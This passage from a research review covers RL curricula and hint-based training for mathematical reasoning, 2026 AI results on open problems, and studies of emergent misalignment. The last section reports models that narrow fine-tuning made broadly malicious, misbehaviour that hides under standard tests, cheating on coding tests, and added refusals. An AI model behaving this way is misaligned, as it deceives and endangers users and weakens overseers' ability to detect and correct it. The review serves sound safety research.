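| Beyond | none in 256 | 113 | 41 | 45 |

A stronger model then writes solutions to a few problems near the boundary. The paper describes 20 per round, ten from Frontier and ten from Beyond, though its appendix lists between 20 and 43. The teacher must justify each step, check its work midway and briefly consider another approach. After SFT on these solutions, the student trains with GRPO on the hardest range of bands that still contains enough problems it sometimes solves. Cai and colleagues then sort the problems again and repeat the process, for three rounds in all.

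They compared this curriculum with ordinary RLVR on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The effect of ordinary RLVR varied widely across models and benchmarks. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH500 by 18.2 points but raised Qwen3-8B's on the 2025 AIME by 24.4, more than the curriculum did.

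The results for individual problems also look very different from ProRL's. Across the five models, the starting versions failed 538 problems in 256 tries. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, and the totals imply that they stopped solving only 38 others. But the counts are not entirely reliable. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper counts 86 unsolved problems before training, while its pass@256 scores imply 53.

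Much of the change in the training problems was sharpening. In its first round, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 25 teacher solutions and then practised only Beyond problems. The number of Beyond problems fell by 72, while the number of Easy problems rose by 929. The model could already solve nearly all of the new Easy problems when given repeated tries, so it mostly learned something general that made it more reliable.

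### Hints that shrink during training

The teacher can also help during RL. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, put part of a teacher's solution in the prompt as a hint and let the student write a complete answer. They found 147 problems, out of 2,000 competition problems, that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 64 tries. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write solutions divided into steps, then measured how often the untrained student succeeded at least once in eight tries, the group size used in their RL.

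| Share of the solution shown | pass@8 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 34.0% |
| Half | 53.6% |
| Three quarters | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

When the model is shown a quarter of the solution, a third of the groups contain a success that GRPO can reinforce. But the model gets no hints at test time, and learning to finish someone else's solution may not teach it to start one, so the hints have to shrink during training.

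Zhu and Han first allow the whole solution as a hint. On each visit to a problem, the program shows a random number of steps, from zero to the current maximum. If at least half the student's answers are correct, that number becomes the new maximum, which never rises. For a six-step solution, the chance of showing no hint starts at one in seven and increases to one in three after a success with two steps shown. By the end of training, about 60% of visits were without hints.

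They trained on 128 of the 147 problems, leaving out those the teacher had failed and a few with long solutions. For comparison, they ran ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems for the same number of steps, and SFT on the teacher's full solutions to the 128.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average pass@1 on nine tests | pass@1 on 22 new problems the base model had failed 64 times | pass@256 on three years of the AIME |
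|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 0.6% | 57.8% |
| SFT on 128 solutions | 39.8% | 13.6% | not reported |
| GRPO on 2,000 problems | 44.3% | 23.9% | 60.0% |
| RL on 128 problems with shrinking hints | 47.3% | 31.8% | 70.0% |

The last column is the best evidence of a wider boundary, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters showed the same 10-point lead over GRPO. The middle column shows that ordinary GRPO can also teach the model to solve some of these problems by training it on others. But with GRPO, the share of the original 147 problems that the model solved at least once in eight tries (pass@8) reached about 24% after 300 to 400 steps and was no higher after 1,200.

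Some of the 147 problems may have been hard mainly because of the length limit. Zhu and Han selected them with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, and a hint shortens the work that remains. As in the grammar experiment, the starting model might have solved some of them with a higher limit.

### Crediting the teacher or RL

Cai and colleagues did not test a version of their method that uses the teacher's solutions without RL. Their ordinary RLVR runs leave out the teacher, but also the repeated sorting and the choice of bands. The 9.8-point gain can therefore only be attributed to the procedure as a whole.

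Zhu and Han come closer to separating the two. SFT on the teacher's solutions raised average pass@1 by 3.0 points, while RL with hints from the same solutions raised it by 10.5 points. They conclude that the gain from RL is not just distillation. But the SFT run took 15 minutes on two GPUs and the RL run took about 90 hours on eight, so the student had far more practice with RL. The SFT run also used only one solution per problem, and they don't report its pass@256 score. Nor do they report results for RL on the same 128 problems without hints, or for SFT followed by RL.

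It may also matter whether the model sees solutions before or during RL. *POPE* (2026) reports that a model trained on human-written solutions for many passes before RL memorises them and explores too little. *POPE* instead puts the solutions in the prompt as guidance during RL, much as Zhu and Han do. Cai and colleagues did get good results with SFT before RL, perhaps because they used few solutions.

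A third possibility is that the teacher's examples mainly helped the student finish its answers or present them properly. Cai and colleagues' starting scores are suspiciously low. Their Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH500 in one try, while Zhu and Han measured 83.5% on the same test for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. A tight length limit, a strict grader or something else in the set-up may have made the larger model score well below its ability. If so, a few well-formatted solutions could have raised even pass@256 without teaching the model any new mathematics.

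A fair test would use the same problems in four conditions: no further training, teacher solutions alone, RL alone, and both. The two conditions with RL should have equal compute, and every model should have ample room to answer. In Qu's experiment with two string operations, RL achieved nothing for Qwen3-1.7B without worked examples that combined the operations. After the model had trained on 100 such examples, RL more than doubled its pass@64. When RL's contribution depends on the examples in this way, the credit can't be divided between them.

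Another control would replace the teacher's solutions with the student's own. This should be easy for Frontier problems, since the sorting stage has already found correct answers. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) does something similar with PrefixRL, in which the model continues from the opening of a correct solution. In most of its experiments, these openings came from the base model that was then trained with RL. On three sets of competition problems not used in training, pass@k was more than 10 points higher than with standard RL and other baselines, for k up to 64. A stronger teacher is therefore not always necessary. The base model could already produce these solutions with enough sampling, but RL might have taken a very long time to find them again.

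## New mathematical results from trained models

Nobody has a solution to an open problem, so no teacher can supply one to a model. A correct solution therefore goes beyond the training data in at least one clear sense, and AI systems produced hundreds of such solutions in 2026. It is much harder to say what made them possible. Pretraining supplies a great deal of known mathematics, and post-training changes how a model uses it. The model may also reason for hours, or generate many attempts while a program rejects the bad ones. Experiments on systems with published methods can partly separate the effects of these factors. For the famous results of autumn 2026, the laboratories have released proofs but very little about training, so outsiders can't tell how much post-training contributed.

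### AlphaProof and practice on variants of one problem

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a silver-medal standard. General-purpose models have since gone far beyond this, but AlphaProof remains useful here because its developers described its training in detail in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, 2025).

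The system uses a network of about 3 billion parameters, pretrained on code and mathematical text. Supervised fine-tuning on about 300,000 human-written proof steps then taught it to use Lean. For the main RL stage, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but the system could still try to prove or disprove them.

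For each statement, the network read the current state of the proof, proposed next steps and estimated how many steps remained. A tree search used these estimates to decide which lines to pursue. When Lean accepted a complete proof or disproof, the network trained on it, which improved later searches.

When this search could not solve a problem, Hubert and colleagues added a second round of RL at the time of use. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then ran the same training loop on the variants and the original together. The network can learn from solving the easier variants, which may help it solve the original. The boundary-aware curriculum of Cai and colleagues uses a similar progression from easier to harder problems, but it relies on solutions from a teacher, which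 AlphaProof did not need. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems this way, taking two to three days for each.

The table gives results on past IMO problems, excluding geometry. A TPU is Google's own AI chip.

| Method | Computation per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Further RL on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
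| Further RL on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

The last row is nearly 15 points above the second, but it used 1,000 times as much computation. Going from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a factor of 360, had raised the score by 10.5 points, or about 1.2 points per doubling of computation. If the score had kept rising at that rate, search alone would have solved about 52% of the problems with 50 TPU-days and 56% with 500. Search probably gives diminishing returns, so the extra training may have added more than the remaining 2 points, but we can't tell from these figures how much more.

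### Reinforcement learning on one open problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) makes a closer comparison between training and search. Its method, TTT-Discover, takes gpt-oss-120b, an already post-trained open model from OpenAI, and runs RL on a single unsolved problem. The aim is to find one excellent solution, so the resulting model doesn't need to be good at anything else and can be discarded afterward.

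The problems all have a graded score. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, for example, the model writes a program that constructs a mathematical function, and each valid function proves an upper bound on a constant. For a program that runs on a graphics chip, the reward is 1 divided by the running time. A graded score avoids the difficulty that ordinary GRPO has with very hard problems, because one failed attempt to break the record can still score higher than another.

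TTT-Discover also changes what RL maximises. The usual objective is the average reward, which favours a model that does fairly well every time. For discovery, a model that usually does worse but occasionally does brilliantly is more useful. Apart from a scaling factor, the method therefore maximises

(1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × reward))

When β is close to 0, this is the ordinary average. As β grows, the best attempts count for more. Suppose one version of the model always scores 0.7, while another scores 0.6 in 95% of its attempts and 1.0 in the other 5%. Their average rewards are 0.70 and 0.62, so the first is better under ordinary RL. With β set to 20, the objective is 0.70 for the first and about 0.85 for the second. The method adjusts β during training to stop a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much at once.

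The other component is search. The model usually receives one of its earlier solutions and tries to improve it. The rule for selecting that solution favours those that scored well or led to good ones, but also sometimes picks ones that have rarely been used. A run has 50 training steps of 512 attempts each, or 25,600 attempts in all.

TTT-Discover set new records on almost every problem its developers tried. On the minimum overlap problem, it lowered the upper bound to 0.380876, from 0.380924 for the best earlier AI system and 0.380927 for the best human result. The mathematical problems in this test typically yield small numerical improvements to known bounds like this one, but the results are new and a program can check them.

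The most informative comparison concerns a graphics-chip program for an operation used in predicting protein structures. The researchers turned training and the reuse of earlier solutions on and off separately, keeping the number of attempts the same. The table gives the best program's running time in microseconds. The fastest human-written program took about 1,371 microseconds.

| | Every attempt starts from nothing | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
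|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Model trained with the new objective | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone achieved almost nothing, while reusing earlier solutions helped a great deal. Only the two together beat the human programmers, and the result also depended on the training objective. With the ordinary average reward, training plus reuse reached 1,986 microseconds, barely better than reuse without training.

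A likely explanation is that each attempt only has to improve on an earlier program. The unchanged model may have no realistic chance of writing the record program from scratch, but some chance of slightly improving a good one. Training raises that chance, and the search saves each improvement for the next attempt to build on. Similarly, in the opening section's ten-step solution, making each step more reliable made a complete solution common.

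How much training and search each contribute varies by task. In removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, the best of 25,600 independent attempts scored 0.62, slightly below the 0.64 of an established method. An evolutionary search that left the model unchanged reached 0.70 and TTT-Discover reached 0.71, so almost all of the gain on this task was available without training.

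By the estimate that Chu and colleagues used, a training step on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so a trained run can use up to four times as much computation as an untrained one with the same number of attempts. Given the same computation, an unchanged model could make considerably more attempts. The extra attempts probably would not close the gap of 860 microseconds in the graphics-chip experiment, but they might well close the gap of 0.01 on the cell data.

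*CURIO* (2026), a follow-up that adds a reward for curiosity, reports that TTT-Discover's programs were less varied than its own at every stage shown on two mathematical problems. So training on a single problem can reduce variety, as ordinary RLVR does, and a run that settles on one approach too early may miss a better one.

### The results of autumn 2026

TTT-Discover improved numerical records, while later results include general theorems and are far more numerous. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and the model solved or partly solved about 9% of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean.

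OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues estimate this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten problems and did not explain in its announcement how it trained the model.

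One line of work in this collection proved that the fastest possible method for multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^(9/4) operations. The schoolbook method takes about n³. Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and decades of further work brought the exponent down to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the optimal exponent to be exactly 2, which is the lowest it could be because the product has n² entries.

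*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the two parts of that result. In early October the model proved that n^2.25 operations are enough to multiply two n × n matrices, up to arbitrarily small changes in the exponent. The proof applies an existing theory of Strassen's to the way polynomials multiply. Human researchers soon found their own proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presents the method as an explicit algorithm.

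The second half, released on 24 November, shows that no method can do better. The 111-page proof starts by assuming that some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin. Such an algorithm could repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate theorem sets a minimum on the resources these networks need, and enough rounds of compression would push them below it, a contradiction. A system can establish an upper bound by generating candidate algorithms and keeping the fastest, but this doesn't work for a lower bound, which has to exclude every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of.

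The proof about fluid motion used more computation, and the account of it gives more detail about how people were involved. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, describes a dispute over whether the prize was meant for this form of the problem. OpenAI's staff had heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. In OpenAI's account, quoted in a blog post of the same title by Willison (2026), the agents had the proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean.

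Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent almost a year on related problems and had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents looked at the pair's private data. However, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company could not at first rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. There is no evidence that their drafts were in the training data. But the case shows that it is an assumption that the training data contained no known solution, and with a closed model only the developer can check it.

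People can also take part more directly, as Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, did when he proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with internal Claude models. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes the publication as a four-page note and a Lean archive of 17 million lines. The archive establishes that the theorem is true, but it can't show which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude, let alone which stage of training gave Claude its ideas.

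### Counterexamples and familiar techniques

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that AI systems' results on open problems are not limited to counterexamples. Among the 300 open problems that papers mention most often, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was similar, at 78 out of 372. If AI systems had produced only counterexamples, the obvious explanation would have been search, in which a system generates and tests candidates with very little insight.

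In the same analysis, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Ranking problems by how often papers mention them favours well-known questions over technically important ones, but no reasonable change in the ranking would remove a jump that large.

The comparison with human results weakens the case for blind search but doesn't rule out other kinds of search. Counterexamples vary in difficulty, and some require as much theory as a proof. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes the disproof as an infinite family of arrangements that have more such pairs than the square grids mathematicians had thought essentially optimal. No finite search could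 have tested every arrangement, so the model also had to prove the result for the whole family. A system can also search for a general proof by trying many lines of argument and discarding those that fail, as AlphaProof did.

Mathematicians who have read the new proofs often recognise the techniques. Roman Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he found one of his favourite techniques in the model's solutions to two problems that had seemed unrelated to him. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Another proof in the collection concerns quantum games played many times in parallel. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that it begins where his own paper stopped and gets further by using techniques probably known to specialists in other fields.

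One of the largest October results, since overtaken by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, was that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the 199-page proof of the 7/8 result introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but that its stated main contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

These cases fit the finding, from much simpler experiments on string functions, that combining known skills in an unfamiliar way can solve problems previously out of reach. But they are also the cases in which somebody happened to recognise a technique, and nobody has checked a random sample of the 372 solutions to count how many contain an idea with no clear precedent.

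### What the evidence can separate

Of the possible sources of the autumn results, Lean is the easiest to assess. In AlphaProof, Lean checked every step of the search, and every part of the main RL stage depended on it. The Navier–Stokes agents finished their proof before a different model translated it into Lean, so a complete formal check did not guide the discovery. More than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof when OpenAI released them. The models may have checked their arguments informally or run calculations, but formal verification evidently wasn't necessary for finding most of these proofs.

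The October results that came from one prompt to one agent did not require large teams of agents, though someone could have submitted the same prompt several times. The zeta-function result is an exception, since OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure.

Long reasoning clearly mattered, because the average solution took hours, but its effect is hard to separate from that of post-training. A base model rarely sustains a useful line of thought for a million tokens, and RL is one of the main ways developers teach models to do so. Giving a base model three hours would not show what three hours of reasoning contributes by itself, because without post-training the model lacks most of the ability to use the time.

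The techniques in a proof also can't establish how much pretraining and post-training each contributed, because different training histories could lead to the same proof. Sauer's technique was in published papers, so the model may have learned it in pretraining. RL may then have taught it to try techniques from distant fields, or only to persist until one worked. A model with better pretraining might have needed less RL to do the same.

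The direct test would compare saved checkpoints from before and after post-training. Both would attempt the same open problems with the same number of tokens, the same tools and no human help. Each would need many attempts per problem, for the same reasons as in competition mathematics. At the cost Leech and colleagues estimate, 1,024 attempts at one problem would total between $100,000 and $1 million. A laboratory could afford that for a few problems, but not for 372. The checkpoints would also have to predate the published solutions, since any later model may have been trained on them.

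OpenAI did something a little like this when it attempted First Proof, a set of research questions that mathematicians had put to AI systems. It prompted several versions of a model during training. But OpenAI says its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, and picked the best of several answers for some problems. If a later version did better, the reason could therefore be longer training, a better hint, or the staff's choice of its best attempt.

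## Narrow training that changes behaviour in unrelated situations

Post-training changes how a model behaves as well as which problems it can solve, and a change in behaviour can spread far beyond the training data. In February 2025, researchers reported that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on insecure code. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that rewarding good conduct in conversations about health also improved a model's conduct in other areas. The leading explanation for both results is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character during pretraining, and narrow training strengthens some of them. The evidence for this explanation is fairly good for harmful behaviour but more limited for good behaviour. In both cases, the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

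### Insecure code and malicious answers

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described the harmful effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The assistant in these examples never mentioned the flaws, and nothing in the data concerned ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

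On eight of these questions, the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the trained model gave them about 20% of the time. It sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, and sometimes recommended illegal or dangerous acts. The researchers had selected these eight questions, and the rate was lower on a larger set they had fixed in advance. The same training also affected several open models, most strongly Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

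Two controls helped to identify the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed aligned, so training on code was not enough to produce the effect. Models also stayed aligned when fine-tuned on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it and did not know about the flaws.

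*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse openly harmful requests that a jailbroken model would carry out. The training therefore had not simply removed the model's safeguards.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found more misaligned behaviour on all six of its tests. The largest increase was 23.1 percentage points on the deception test, compared with 13.4 on a general alignment test. The paper suggests that the model may treat undisclosed flaws more as deception than as general malice, which would fit the control with the security class.

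Bad advice can have a stronger effect than bad code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports, on 168 questions from outside their training subjects, with eight answers to each. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. A model that learns to cheat on programming tests during RL can also start to misbehave more broadly.

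### Characters learned in pretraining

A model can fit the insecure code in at least two ways. It can learn to write flawed code and change nothing else, or it can become more like a character who would secretly sabotage a user's program. Pretraining data contains many such characters, in fiction and elsewhere, and they also do other harmful things. If fine-tuning makes the model more like these characters, the model takes on their other harmful behaviour too.

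A simplified calculation shows how few examples this might take. Suppose a model initially treats a malicious assistant as 10,000 times less likely than a well-meaning one. The malicious assistant would leave a flaw in its code half the time, and the well-meaning one 5% of the time. Each flawed answer then makes the malicious assistant ten times more likely than before, relative to the well-meaning one. After four examples the two are equally likely, and after six the malicious one is 100 times more likely. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both assistants would provide it about equally often, so the odds hardly change.

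Real fine-tuning adjusts a network's weights and doesn't have to follow this rule. There are also more than two possible characters. A careless programmer who meant no harm would fit the flawed code about as well as a saboteur would. This may be one reason the fine-tuned model gives harmful answers only some of the time.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They generated wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these subjects made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice how to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing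 a bank. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones.

RL produced the same effect in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, when the grader rewarded wrong answers. The fine-tuning answers came from a model instructed to be wrong and might have carried traces of a malicious style, whereas a reward is only a number and can't describe a character. Wang and colleagues conclude that RL may be drawing on something the model already represents. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes described itself as having a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

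The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. Like Shi and colleagues' crosscoder, it picks out features, but in one model at a time. Of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning. They then added each one to the original GPT-4o's activity to see whether the model gave misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

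One feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role in chats. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. The increase in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the experiments from every aligned one.

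Several of the other features were related to sarcasm and affected behaviour differently. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of behaviour. Narrow training therefore seems to strengthen a mixture of traits, so describing the result as "a character" is a convenient simplification.

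*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreaks, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Adding a single feature to an aligned model could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with the features that caused misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

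### Correcting the behaviour, or hiding it

Very little data was needed to reverse the effect in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. After 35 steps with four examples each (120 examples by the paper's count), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5%.

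The two corrected models still differed in that the one trained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code. That training had mostly suppressed the broad misbehaviour but left more of the narrow habit, so the two behaviours can change separately.

A low misalignment score on ordinary questions may also give a false impression of safety. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned on the standard questions whatever the proportion of insecure code. But when the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, concerned coding, the model gave misaligned answers, and it did so more often when insecure code made up more of its training data. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved similarly. The good examples taught these models to behave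 well in most situations but did not remove the bad behaviour in situations that resembled the insecure-code data.

Changes in a model's internal features may be detectable before its answers become misaligned. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data, misaligned answers appeared only once 75% of the code examples or 25% of the health examples were wrong. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when 5% of the data was incorrect.

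The effect also depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an earlier experiment in which insecure code produced no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B. Its tests covered four model families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and each model was trained twice to check whether results repeated. Models that were better aligned at the start showed the largest declines. So the GPT-4o result does not establish that narrow harmful training will make any given model broadly misaligned.

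### Rewarding fifteen beneficial traits

If training on one kind of bad behaviour can make a model worse in general, training on good behaviour might make it better in general. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness about uncertainty, caution about irreversible harm, and corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown).

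A language model wrote the training conversations by combining a trait with one of twelve subject areas, such as law, education or engineering. Truthfulness in health might mean correcting an unsupported medical claim, and caution in engineering might mean installing a risky update in stages. The conversations involved conflicting interests or uncertain facts, so that the model being trained could not do well just by refusing or being agreeable. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response, which determined the reward.

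The researchers compared two RL runs with equal compute. The baseline used OpenAI's standard RL data, and the other replaced 5% of that data with the trait conversations. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 on average and the trait-trained model scored 0.607.

The more important tests were 53 evaluations that the researchers had not built around the traits, covering deception, cheating on tasks, safety, health advice and other matters. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

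Another control kept the trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model improved on seven. So the gains depended on what the grader rewarded, not only on exposure to the conversations.

### From health to deception and code

In the strictest test of transfer, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The table compares the resulting model with the baseline on four tests that aren't about health. Higher scores are better.

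| Test | Baseline | After health-only trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding general misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |

The first difference could easily be chance, but the others were statistically significant. The health-only model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 points. Another model, trained on the traits without any health or science conversations, still improved on health tests.

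However, the tests may be closer to the training than their subjects suggest, because a grader for honesty about medicine and a test of honesty about code both reward honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this point and regard it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits influence behaviour in many situations.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. On the alignment tests, the baseline refused 13.2% of the time and the model trained on all subjects refused 23.9%. In everyday conversations, the rates were 1.5% and 2.7%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.110.

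But seven of those 20 tests measured the trained traits. Those seven improved by about 0.20 on average, while the other 13 improved by only about 0.06. On four tests of scheming, deception and compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, the difference was between −0.003 and 0.016, which is close to zero. This comparison may understate the improvement, because it leaves out cases where the baseline did something harmful and the trait-trained model rightly refused. Still, refusals may account for most of the improvement on some of the tests most relevant to safety.

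The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well only in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from people's real use of OpenAI's products, which should make them harder to recognise as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The reported error bars reflect variation between test samples but not between training runs, so repeating the runs would help show how much of this gain comes from the training data.

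### Resistance to harmful prompts and later training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the good behaviour. In one experiment, they began each conversation with an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser. On five health and mental-health tests, the baseline model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. An instruction to be a careful and helpful adviser improved both models by about the same amount. The training therefore made the model harder to push towards harm without making it less responsive to other instructions.

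The other experiment involved fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, as in the work on emergent misalignment. The table shows how far the scores fell.

| Test | Model before RL | After trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

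On HealthBench, the two models got worse by nearly the same amount, so the fine-tuning worked on both. But the damage spread much less in the model with trait training. As with the corrected GPT-4o models, the narrow behaviour and the broad effect did not change together.

The comparison model in this experiment had received no RL, whereas the baseline in the other experiments had received ordinary RL. A long RL run of any kind might make a model's existing behaviour harder to change, and Jagadeesh and colleagues say their result is compatible with this. Repeating the fine-tuning on the ordinary RL baseline would distinguish between the two explanations.

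### A replication on open models

OpenAI did not release its training data or environments, so outsiders had to build their own. Samyani and Jozdien did this in December 2026 for *Beneficial Trait RL*, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. They trained only a small set of added weights, running GRPO for 100 steps with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, or 51,200 answers in all.

The main results also held for this model. Trait training improved its scores on the traits in subjects left out of training and on alignment benchmarks, and it made the model more resistant to prompts that assigned it a harmful character. This is evidence that the effect does not depend on something peculiar to OpenAI's data.

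The effects were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to improve these models, or that newer models may already behave so well on the tests that they have little room to improve, a problem similar to that of headroom in capability experiments. The effect may also depend on how a model's developer trained it beforehand, since the one clear success, like the original result, was on an OpenAI model. Training the two weaker models on better data and testing them on harder evaluations would help to decide between these explanations.

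### Documents about AI in pretraining

If post-training strengthens characters that a model learned earlier, changing the pretraining data should change which characters it can strengthen. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026, first released in December 2025), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether text about AI systems has this effect. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on datasets that differed only in what they contained about AI. Some included extra synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI system faced a difficult choice and behaved well, and others included documents in which it behaved badly.

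The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The documents about good behaviour reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and the documents about bad behaviour increased it. Many of the documents used the same scenarios as the test, but the effects also appeared on questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

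A model choosing at random between two options would pick the misaligned one half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect no strong tendency either way. The fall to 9% is better evidence that the documents taught the model a disposition, or at least which answer an AI system is supposed to give.

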